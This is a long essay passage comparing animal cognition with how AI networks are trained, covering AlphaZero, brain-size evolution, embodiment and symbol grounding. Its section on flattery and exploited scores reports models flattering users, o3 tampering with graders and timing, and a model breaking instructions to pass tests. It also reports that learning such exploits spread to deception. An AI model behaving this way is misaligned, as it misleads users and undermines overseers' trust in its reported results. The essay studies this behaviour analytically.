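AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest case. It starts with random weights and the rules of the game, and sees no human games. For each position, its network gives a probability pₐ to every legal move a and an estimate v of the final result. A search then looks several moves ahead and produces improved probabilities πₐ. When the game ends with result z, training reduces

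(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term has the same form as the next-token loss, but here the network imitates its own search instead of people.

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity. They found many, which became easier to detect as training went on. Copying cannot explain this result, but the rules of chess can, because anyone who wants to win benefits from keeping track of which side has more pieces. The convergence is therefore real, but its cause is specific to chess. The choice of openings also developed differently. Human players began with a few and added others over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero began with many and narrowed them down.

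A search for human concepts cannot find concepts that people lack. Barton and Barrett raise the same problem about tests of animals. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were better reflected in AlphaZero's games than in human games. Four grandmasters tried positions based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions.

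Four players are a small sample, and the method would have discarded any concept too strange to teach. Still, the two studies suggest that AlphaZero shares some concepts with human players and has others they had not found. This supports the view that there is more than one way to be good at chess, but it is poor evidence about planning or learning in general, since AlphaZero only plays board games.

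*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to networks trained only on images, without labels or captions. It compares these networks with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. Training raised the average brain score from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best-predicted spot in the brain reached 0.45. The networks matched early visual areas first and frontal areas only after much more training.

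The team also trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. The type of image affected how closely the networks matched brains, and overall the largest networks trained on the greatest number of everyday photographs scored highest. But the people in the scanners were also looking at everyday scenes, which gave networks trained on such scenes an advantage. Some of the everyday photographs came from Instagram, where people choose what is worth showing, and the experiment doesn't separate the influence of photographers from that of the ordinary human surroundings they photograph.

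Video provides some evidence that artificial networks can learn to expect objects to persist, as animals do. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a Meta network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one of which showed a physically impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Psychologists use similar events with infants, who tend to look longer at the impossible one. V-JEPA's predictions were worse for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on one benchmark, but in only 62% on another, where guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA learned without text, and objects persist whether or not anyone films them, so it more likely learned this from how the physical world behaves than by copying people. The uneven results suggest that what it learned is less general than the same ability in infants.

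### Abilities gained from checkable problems

Reinforcement learning can reward a language model for being right rather than for sounding like a person. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a pretrained model it had trained further on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions at this stage. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model also began to write longer answers and go back over its steps.

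Going back over one's steps helps to produce right answers, so the reward can encourage it independently of imitation. But R1-Zero had already been pretrained on human text. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared several models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when allowed hundreds of attempts. In those cases, training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues worked mainly with fairly small models, so longer training of larger ones may add abilities that pretraining did not provide.

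Self-checking in a model like R1-Zero is therefore better evidence for a general constraint than self-checking in a model that has only been pretrained, but weaker evidence than self-checking in an independent lineage, such as a system that had never learned from human text. If a general constraint would produce self-checking with probability 0.9, and habits left over from pretraining would produce it with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

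### Language models as a cultural technology

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare language models with animals at all. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large AI models are best understood as a cultural and social technology, not as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A price, for instance, summarises what many buyers and sellers know without any of them having to explain it. Similarly, a language model summarises and recombines what people have written.

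On this view, a language model differs from a crow as a library differs from a reader. A library contains human plans, jokes and complaints, but this isn't evidence that the library itself can plan, joke or complain. Similarly, people often write about their feelings, so a model trained on their text might write about feelings without having any.

The cultural-technology view fits pretraining well but AlphaZero badly, because AlphaZero found strong moves without any human games to summarise. Models trained on checkable problems, such as writing programs that must pass tests, fall in between. They depend on what people have written, but a program can pass its tests even if nobody has written one like it before.

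The view also leaves open whether a system could be both a cultural technology and an intelligent agent. People learn most of what they know from others, and we still count them as intelligent. The origin of a model's skill matters a great deal to the claim that artificial systems will develop animal-like capacities or motives, though not to the claim that AI is feasible, which depends only on behaviour. A model trained on human text may show those traits because people do, and a system that became intelligent in some other way might not.

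## What animals were selected for and what networks are trained for

Complex cognition in animals is evidence about artificial networks only if the pressures that produced it also act on networks. Biologists have proposed three main kinds of pressure: living in groups, finding food and coping with a changing environment. They still disagree about which mattered most, and each proposal gives different reasons for expecting or doubting that training will produce the same abilities.

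### Company, food and changing seasons

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, animals in groups need to be clever because they have to keep track of relationships, choose partners and outwit rivals. The rivals are also getting cleverer, so this may start an arms race. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) reviews the evidence for and against it. Pinyon jays, which are highly social, do better than less social corvids at transitive inference, such as working out that A outranks C from seeing that A outranks B and B outranks C. But an owl that does not live in groups has one of the largest forebrains, relative to the whole brain, of any bird.

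Supporters of the social explanation often cite dolphins. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, argues that dolphins and primates live in such different physical surroundings that social pressures must explain their similar abilities. Dolphins also pass the mirror test, though their frontal lobes are built quite differently from those of apes. The argument is weakened, however, because dolphins and apes share other traits besides a social life, such as being long-lived mammals.

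The ecological intelligence hypothesis holds that the demands of finding food selected for intelligence. Ripe fruit is harder to find than leaves because it is scattered and soon gone, while leaves are nearly everywhere. Fruit-eating spider monkeys have larger brains for their size than leaf-eating howler monkeys, and grey-cheeked mangabeys seem to take recent weather into account when deciding whether to revisit a fruit tree. A third proposal, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, holds that large brains help animals adjust when conditions change. Ashton and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,200 bird species in which larger-brained birds were more likely to live in more variable environments.

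### Diet and group size in primates

Robin Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Later studies of social life gave conflicting results. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* describes one study that found the largest brains in monogamous species and another that found them in species where several males and females live and mate together. Both results were presented as support for the hypothesis that social life drove the evolution of larger brains, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

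In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), DeCasien, Williams and Higham tested whether diet, group size, social system and mating system predicted brain size, correcting for body size and for how closely the species were related. They used more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). Diet predicted brain size, but the social measures did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

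The effect of fruit has two possible explanations. Finding fruit and getting it out of its skin may take more intelligence, or fruit may simply supply the energy that a large brain needs. Only the first involves selection for intelligence. If the second is right, the closest equivalent in AI is more computing power, and we can infer little from the diet result about what networks would have to be trained on.

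Correlations of this kind also don't establish the direction of causation. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups or more variable places.

### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, similar to the hidden-object test used with infants, the animal had to search for food in its new place instead of its old one. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Variety of diet also predicted success, particularly in primates, but group size did not.

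*The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) objects that these results do not show how self-control evolved. Holding back a useless movement is easier than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The sample also included few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds hold back movements as well as great apes do, with far smaller brains.

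Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed MacLean's data along with several other datasets and found that tests meant to measure self-control often did not correlate with one another. Among 18 primate species, success in the moved-food test correlated with group size and with how far the group travelled each day, while success in the tube test was more closely related to diet. Dunbar and Shultz suggest that a group stays together only if its members will stop eating when the others want to rest, and that this takes self-control. However, their samples were small, and they counted daily travel as a social measure although animals also travel to find food. Much the same data can therefore support either a dietary or a social explanation, depending on the analysis.

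### Magpies in larger groups

Studies within one species avoid some of these problems. Ashton and colleagues tested 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds on four tasks, including learning which lid colour hid food and remembering where food was. Birds in larger groups needed fewer attempts on all four tasks. The difference was absent in young birds 100 days after they left the nest, clear by 200 days and larger by 300, so it probably developed through experience.

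The study therefore tests whether group life trains a magpie to be clever. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, notes that this is a different question from whether group life selected for clever magpies. He also suggests that hunger could explain the results, since all the tests used food rewards and birds in larger groups may have been hungrier and so more focused. The team checked body mass and foraging efficiency but did not directly test how much the birds wanted to eat.

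Follow-up studies suggest that particular kinds of contact matter more than the size of the group. In *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, the best predictors of cognitive development were how many birds' calls a fledgling responded to and how many birds were aggressive towards it. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, observed 89 adults for about 428 hours and found that contact with outsiders did not predict success in food-based tasks. But birds that met rival groups more often showed a larger difference between their reactions to recordings of one intruder and of three. They seem to have improved at the specific skill they practised without improving at cognitive tasks in general.

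### A model that grows a human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used a mathematical model to try to establish causes rather than correlations. Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which help her obtain energy in four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The model uses measurements of how much energy brain tissue consumes. González-Forero and Gardner then searched for the mixture of challenges that would produce adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

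| Challenge | Share in the best fit for *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 60% |
| With a partner against nature | 30% |
| Pair against pair | 10% |
| One individual against another | 0% |

More cooperation led to smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills instead of developing their own. For brains to reach human size, individuals also had to keep benefiting from learning as their skill increased. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, since there was always more to learn from others.

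Later versions of the model kept the mixture of challenges but changed the explanation. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, found that brain size increased in the model without being directly selected for. Selection favoured fertility, measured by the number of mature egg follicles, and brain size increased because the two were genetically correlated. This result partly reflects the model's assumptions that survival is the same for everyone and fertility depends only on follicles, which mean that a larger brain cannot improve survival. The model's timing is also wrong in places. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much earlier than the fossils indicate, and that brain size in simulated *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

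Still, if an ability can spread as a by-product, because it is tied to something else that selection favours, a network can also develop an ability that nobody trained it for.

### Short-lived and mostly solitary

Cephalopods, which are mostly solitary, are the hardest case for the social explanation. Most octopuses and cuttlefish also die within a year or two, soon after breeding, so they have little time to benefit from what they learn.

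In *Grow Smart and Die Young* (2019), Piero Amodio and colleagues tried to explain why octopuses and cuttlefish are intelligent but short-lived. The ancestors of these animals had an outer shell, as the nautilus still does. Losing it let them move into new habitats but exposed their soft bodies to many predators. Amodio and colleagues propose that predators and difficult foraging then favoured flexible behaviour, and that predators also kept lives short, because an animal that will probably be eaten soon gains little by breeding later. In a published reply, Ernesto Mollo and colleagues suggested that intelligence came first and the loss of the shell was a by-product. Amodio's team defended their original order. The dispute is difficult to settle because fossils preserve shells much better than behaviour.

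Cuttlefish also show that one kind of behaviour can have different causes. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found that cuttlefish would ignore a piece of prawn for up to 130 seconds to get a live shrimp, which they preferred. The researchers suggested that this patience might come from spending long periods motionless in camouflage. If so, an ability that may help baboons stay together evolved in cuttlefish for another reason. The absence of social life in training is therefore not a strong reason to doubt that AI is feasible, though it is a better reason to doubt that networks will develop the particular abilities that group life produces.

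### What training rewards

Artificial networks don't have to find fruit or hide from seals, as some animals do. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* that current research is about "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. He adds, in a line quoted in Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

He set out the contrast more fully that November. Natural selection, writes Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, gave animals a drive to preserve themselves, emotions such as fear and anger, and a great deal of brainpower for dealing with one another. Language models are under three other pressures:

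- **Predicting human text.** Most of the training signal comes from here, and it produces an imitator that can take on almost any style or character.
- **Solving tasks with a score.** Reinforcement learning favours working out what the task's designers will reward.
- **Pleasing people.** Developers try out versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep those that bring people back, which favours flattery.

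Karpathy thinks these pressures matter more than the differences in hardware or learning algorithm, because they determine what a system becomes as it improves. His essay is an informal list without experiments, but its predictions about flattery and scores are testable.

### Flattery and exploited scores

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the new version before its release had generally liked it.

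In a study that October, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. Participants in their experiments still rated the flattering answers as better. This may explain why the pressure persists, since a developer who trains on such ratings will get more flattery without anyone intending it. The evidence concerns only what models do, so it doesn't establish Karpathy's claim that a model "deeply craves" approval.

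Exploiting a score means obtaining the reward without doing the task. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research problems, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of other tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could read the scoring code in the research problems. When asked to speed up a program, for example, o3 found the answer the grader had already calculated and interfered with the timing. Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed more than half of the tasks in some versions.

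Training always relies on some measurement of success, and a capable network may find ways to raise that measurement without doing the intended task better. Natural selection has no separate measurement that an animal could exploit. An animal can fool a rival or a mate, but selection favors the deception only if it results in more surviving offspring.

Pretraining and reward can also interact. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to exploit the scoring of programming tasks also became more deceptive in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that such exploits were acceptable prevented most of the spread to other situations, although the model still used the exploits. A plausible explanation is that models learn from human text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so the effect of a reward depends on what a model learned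 in pretraining.

### Abilities without a matching pressure

The table compares several animal abilities with the closest pressure in ordinary training.

| Ability | What favours it in animals | Closest pressure in training |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what others know and want | Rivals, partners and offspring | Predicting what characters and speakers will say next |
| Keeping track of allies for years | Living in a stable group | Very little, since each conversation usually starts afresh |
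| Remembering hundreds of food stores | Starvation in winter | Finding details in a long text |
| Waiting for a larger reward | Foraging, hiding or staying with a group | Long tasks that are scored at the end |
| Avoiding injury and predators | Death before breeding | None |

The first row shows how a network can face an animal's problem indirectly. Keeping track of which characters know about the murder helps a network predict the next line of a detective story. But the network is trained to predict social behaviour as people describe it, and it suffers no consequences if one character betrays another.

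Training several networks together can restore some of the missing pressure. AlphaZero's opponent improved as fast as it did, which is the kind of arms race the social hypothesis describes. In 2025, Bo Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to play simple games against itself, including a reduced form of poker, and its results on mathematics problems also improved. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, came closer to primate politics. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and often break them. Over 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than once. However, it had learned to negotiate largely from human players' messages, and its alliances ended with each game.

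Many of the agents that developers now train to work together are copies of one model and share one score. They have no conflicting interests, so they are more like workers in an ant colony than baboons. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, relying on partners reduced the need for individual skill. Cooperative training might have a similar effect on individual copies, though nobody can infer that from a model of human bodies. The magpie results suggest that the type of interaction matters more than the number of agents.

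Long tasks recreate a different part of an animal's situation, because a model that works for hours before receiving a score has to plan, keep notes and sometimes give up an easy partial success. But the consequences of its choices usually end with the task, whereas an animal that gathers too little food in summer can go hungry in winter.

### Uneven abilities

Language models can solve difficult mathematical problems and still make mistakes on tasks that people find easy. Karpathy expects this because a model is not eliminated for failing at one task, while an animal has to handle all the tasks its survival depends on. He exaggerates when he writes that for an animal "failing at any task means death", since lions survive even though most of their hunts fail. But a simple calculation supports his general idea.

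Suppose an animal has to survive two dangers, with probabilities p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.3. It survives both with probability

p₁ · p₂ = 0.27.

Suppose an animal must succeed at two independent tasks to reproduce, and its success rates are 0.9 and 0.3. Its chance of reproducing is then 0.27. Raising the higher rate by 0.05 increases this chance to 0.285, while raising the lower rate by the same amount increases it to 0.315, a gain three times as large. If a network has the same two success rates but its training score is their average, either improvement raises the score from 0.6 to 0.625. Training will then improve whichever task is easier to improve, whether or not it is the weaker one. A task that never appears in training adds nothing to the score.

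Pretraining is a partial exception. Reducing the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, is the same as increasing the product of those probabilities, so very bad predictions receive a large correction. But the loss gives every token equal weight. A low probability for the correct digit in a drug dose adds no more to the loss than the same probability for the correct adjective in a restaurant review, whereas in natural selection a mistake counts according to its effect on survival and offspring.

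Karpathy's example of unevenness, counting the letters in "strawberry", is a poor one because language models receive text as tokens, not single letters. The failure comes at least partly from the form of the input, as when a person fails to see ultraviolet markings on a flower.

A stronger objection is that animals are specialists too. Among birds that stay put for the winter, populations that store food tend to have a larger hippocampus and better long-term spatial memory than those that don't. Blackburn and colleagues cite evidence that physical and social skills are separate in magpies, and scores on the self-control tests that Dunbar and Shultz compared often did not correlate across primate species. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* describes pheasants that did badly on such tests but ate a wider range of foods. Such unevenness doesn't surprise people, because they don't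 expect a chickadee that remembers its stores all winter to do long division.

Much of the apparent unevenness in language models' abilities comes from comparing them with people. Even so, animals differ from networks in that their weaknesses lie mostly in things they rarely need to do. A wild chickadee's ancestors all survived to breed in spring, so none of them can have been hopeless at finding food, keeping warm or avoiding hawks. A network has no comparable set of tasks it must be able to do, and people can give it any task they like, including many that its training never tested.

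## Bodies, senses and meaning

Every clever animal has a body and senses, and a language model that has learned only from text has neither. Critics of AI often call this difference embodiment, but the word covers at least three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- An animal has to act in order to learn to perceive.
- Words mean something only to a system that can sense what they are about.
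- The body does part of the work of cognition, so a brain or network without one has more to do.

Even researchers who study how concepts depend on the senses find the word too broad. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that concepts may get their meaning from regularities in the environment, such as the constant downward pull of gravity, as well as from the body.

Comparing species cannot test any of these claims, because all intelligent animals have bodies, just as they all have neurons. The evidence has to come from animals with altered experience, people who lack a sense, and artificial systems.

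### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that people still cite as proof that perception requires action. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs inside a lit, striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, and bars and chains transferred its movements to a small gondola carrying the other. Both kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only the active one could change its view by walking.

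The active kittens soon behaved normally. They stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and blinked when an object came at them. When placed above a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other, they stepped down onto the shallow side. The passive kittens did none of this reliably. Their eyes still followed moving objects, so they were not simply blind.

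The result supports a narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn from it. All the tests required the kittens to move in response to something they saw, so the passive kittens may have seen the drop without knowing how to respond. They had also spent weeks in a gondola where moving their legs did not change the view, which may have taught them to ignore what they saw. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they passed the tests. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens that could not walk around, but had something interesting to watch, also learned to avoid the deep side.

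Hein went on to study which movements matter. His *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* describes a fixed order of learning, in which kittens cannot learn to reach for things by sight until they can walk by sight. He then proposed that eye movements provide an innate link between vision and movement. If so, even a kitten in a gondola was acting in an important way when it moved its eyes.

Artificial networks can show what a system learns without acting. Networks trained only on photographs can recognise objects, and V-JEPA, trained only to predict parts of videos, learned to predict that objects would persist. So perception in general does not require action. The kittens probably lacked knowledge of how their own movements changed what they saw, which is useful to a robot but not to a network that only labels photographs.

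### The dictionary and the octopus

The claim about meaning has a longer philosophical history. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to more Chinese characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad thought that the AI programs of his time, which manipulated symbols by rules, were in the same position, because their symbols had meaning only for the people who read them. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's own words or internal states could be about anything.

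In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen life on land, but it becomes expert at predicting which signals follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself. Its small talk is convincing, but Bender and Koller expected it to fail when the castaway asked for help with something new, such as building a catapult for coconuts, because it would not know what a coconut or a rope was.

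That prediction about behaviour has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to requests of this kind, so in their version of the story the castaways might never detect the octopus. The question is then whether its messages mean anything apart from what the castaways read into them.

This version of the octopus thought experiment is not an objection to the feasibility of AI, because Chalmers defined AI by behaviour. An octopus whose advice on catapults always worked would meet that definition, whatever its signals meant to it. The thought experiment is more relevant to whether a model's statements are about the world in the way a person's are.

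### Reference at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models refer to things in the world, even if they have learned only from text. They separate two kinds of grounding that people often confuse. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sights, sounds and movements represented inside the same system, while referential grounding connects it to the thing itself. Adding a camera supplies the first kind but not automatically the second, because a network's representation of a picture of a dog is also a list of numbers, which leaves open what makes those numbers about dogs.

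They illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network trained to predict such recordings from millions of lifetimes would connect the word "dog" with barking, fur and the pull of a lead, but it would have learned all of this from records of people's encounters with dogs. It would have no more direct contact with dogs than a language model has, although its records would contain far more information.

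On their account, referential grounding requires an internal state that carries information about something in the world and that has been useful to the system, through evolution or learning, because it carried that information.

Information about a thing can pass through many people before it reaches a speaker. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others say or write, yet they can talk about it. A language model adds one more step to this process.

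Usefulness is harder to establish. Pretraining rewards a model for matching text, even when the text wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, often rewards true answers, and whether "Canberra" is the true answer depends on facts about Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that internal states have the function of tracking the facts if they survive this training because they help the model give true answers. When those states fail to track the facts, the model is wrong about the world and not just about the text.

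One weakness of this argument is that the rewards often depend on what people believe is true. If every rater thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward "Sydney". But parents also correct children based on their own beliefs, and few people conclude that the children's words refer to nothing.

Critics dispute the argument on several grounds. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), if models refer at all, it is because people's habits of referring to things leave traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations. A model's ability to refer would then come from people and would not be evidence of convergence. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad still holds that language models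 completely lack the connection to the senses that gives human words their meaning. He suggests that the models may do so well without it because of constraints built into human language that show up only at very large scale.

A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of their argument objected that a thermometer also tracks temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they claim only that some of a model's internal states are about things, not that the model understands them. But then being right about reference would establish rather little, because on the same account neurons that detect edges are about edges, and nobody thinks those neurons understand anything.

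### How models rate smells and movements

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) suggests a more practical approach of looking for measurable differences between the concepts of systems with and without senses. If there are none, it is hard to argue that grounding matters for the question at hand.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Thousands of people had rated these words for earlier studies. Some had judged, for example, how exciting or how easy to imagine a word like "flower" is, and others how strongly they experience it by smell or through actions of the torso. The team gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, then tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed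 with one another.

| Type of rating | Number of scales | Comparisons where models did not clearly fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement, such as pleasantness or size | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory, such as smell, taste or touch | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor, such as actions of the hand or foot | 5 | 2 of 20 |

Each comparison pairs one model with one scale. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and motor scales.

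The standard is generous because individual ratings are noisy, so a model that gives roughly the average opinion can agree with people better than they agree with each other. The models were also asked what human beings think about each word, which they could know without any experience of their own. Their poor performance on movement is therefore striking. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, or that people may write about movement less, but the ratings are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

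GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. The models trained on images improved most over the text-only models on scales related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and about 26% in Gemini's over PaLM. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, regard language models as a powerful tool for separating what each kind of experience contributes to concepts.

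But images were not the only difference between the models, and the results for taste suggest that other differences also had an effect. On the taste scale, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was 0.05 below. GPT-4 could not taste anything, and taste ratings have almost no correlation with visual ratings. But Gemini's gap was nearly as large as PaLM's (5.03 and 5.46).

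Further training can also make up for some of what is missing. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning models on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved the models' other ratings. Because the training ratings came from people with bodies, the result shows that a model can learn the pattern second-hand, without gaining any senses, but not that bodies are irrelevant to it.

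Training on images does not make a model use visual information as people do. "He hammered the nail into the wall" implies a horizontal nail, and people recognise a picture of a nail faster when its direction matches the sentence. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapted such tests for models trained on both images and text. The models were sensitive to the colours and shapes that sentences implied, but not to sizes or directions.

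### Colour in people born blind

People born blind learn about colour almost entirely from what others say, much as a language model learns about it from what people write. According to *Consensus Paper*, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and can reason about what causes an object's colour and what effects it has. In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people reasoned alike about unfamiliar objects on an imaginary island. Both groups expected two natural objects of the same kind to share a colour, but not two artefacts whose colour didn't affect their use.

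Some of this knowledge concerns things a teacher wouldn't think to mention. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, which they had learned through language, but they did not use colour when sorting the foods into groups.

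A word can therefore have meaning for someone who lacks the sense it concerns. This refutes the strongest version of the claim about meaning, that every word needs its own sensory experience. It doesn't show that a system could understand words without any senses, because people born blind can still hear, touch and move around, and they may understand colour partly by comparing it with properties they do perceive, such as texture. Nobody grows up with language but no senses, so researchers can test that case only in artificial systems.

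### Where an octopus puts its elbow

An octopus arm has no bones and can bend anywhere, so it should be very hard to control. In work published in 2005 and 2006, Germán Sumbre and colleagues filmed octopuses bringing food to their mouths. The arm temporarily stiffened into two segments of similar length joined by a bend, like a human arm at the elbow.

In recordings from the muscles, one wave of activity starts at the base of the arm and another starts where the suckers hold the food. The waves travel towards each other and the bend forms where they meet, which suggests that the meeting point determines where the arm bends. If both waves travel at speed v and the food is a distance L along the arm, they meet after L/(2v), at L/2 from the base.

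The halfway point is the right place for the bend because the mouth is at the base of the arms. If the segments have lengths a and b, folding the arm brings the food to within |a − b| of the base. If 20 centimetres of arm were divided into segments of 12 and 8, the food would stop 4 centimetres short, whereas two segments of 10 would bring it all the way. The colliding waves produce equal segments wherever the food is on the arm, so the octopus's brain doesn't have to measure the distance or calculate the position of the bend.

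The waves depend on nerves in the arm and on muscle, so this is partly a case of computing outside the brain. Other examples involve no nerves. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of mechanical legs whose shape and weight let them walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer.

Barton and Barrett think cognition cannot be separated from sensing and moving, so they would reject a sceptic's claim that bringing food to the mouth is control rather than cognition. Even if they are right, the objection to AI is weak. An engineer can build the same shortcut into a robot, or leave it out and have a computer calculate the bend. A language model has no arm to control, so it loses nothing by lacking the shortcut.

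The example does count against expecting animal-like capacities in artificial networks. If animals owe some abilities to the way their limbs work, then a network trained without limbs has no particular reason to develop them, however closely it resembles a brain. (A body also has needs, such as food, which may be a source of motives, but that is a separate question from what it can do.)

### Robots that learn from video and text

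Connecting a language model to a robot does not by itself give the model anything like an animal's experience. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model turned a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps like finding the apple and picking it up, which a separate controller carried out. Because the robot's successes and failures did not change the language model's weights, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, the model was no better connected to apples than before.

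Newer systems train perception, language and movement together. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. These models receive camera images, instructions and readings from the robot's joints, and produce movements. Training keeps the internal states that lead to the right movements, so these systems have a better claim to grounding through action than SayCan had.

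Physical Intelligence trained π0.5, released in April 2025, on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, along with data from other robots and images and text from the web. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training showed mobile robots doing housework. The robot could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. Without the web data, it was worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects, so knowledge from pictures and text that no robot had acted on evidently helped it act.

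In November 2025 the company reported that a later model, π\*0.6, had also improved with practice, learning from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, its hourly completion rate more than doubled.

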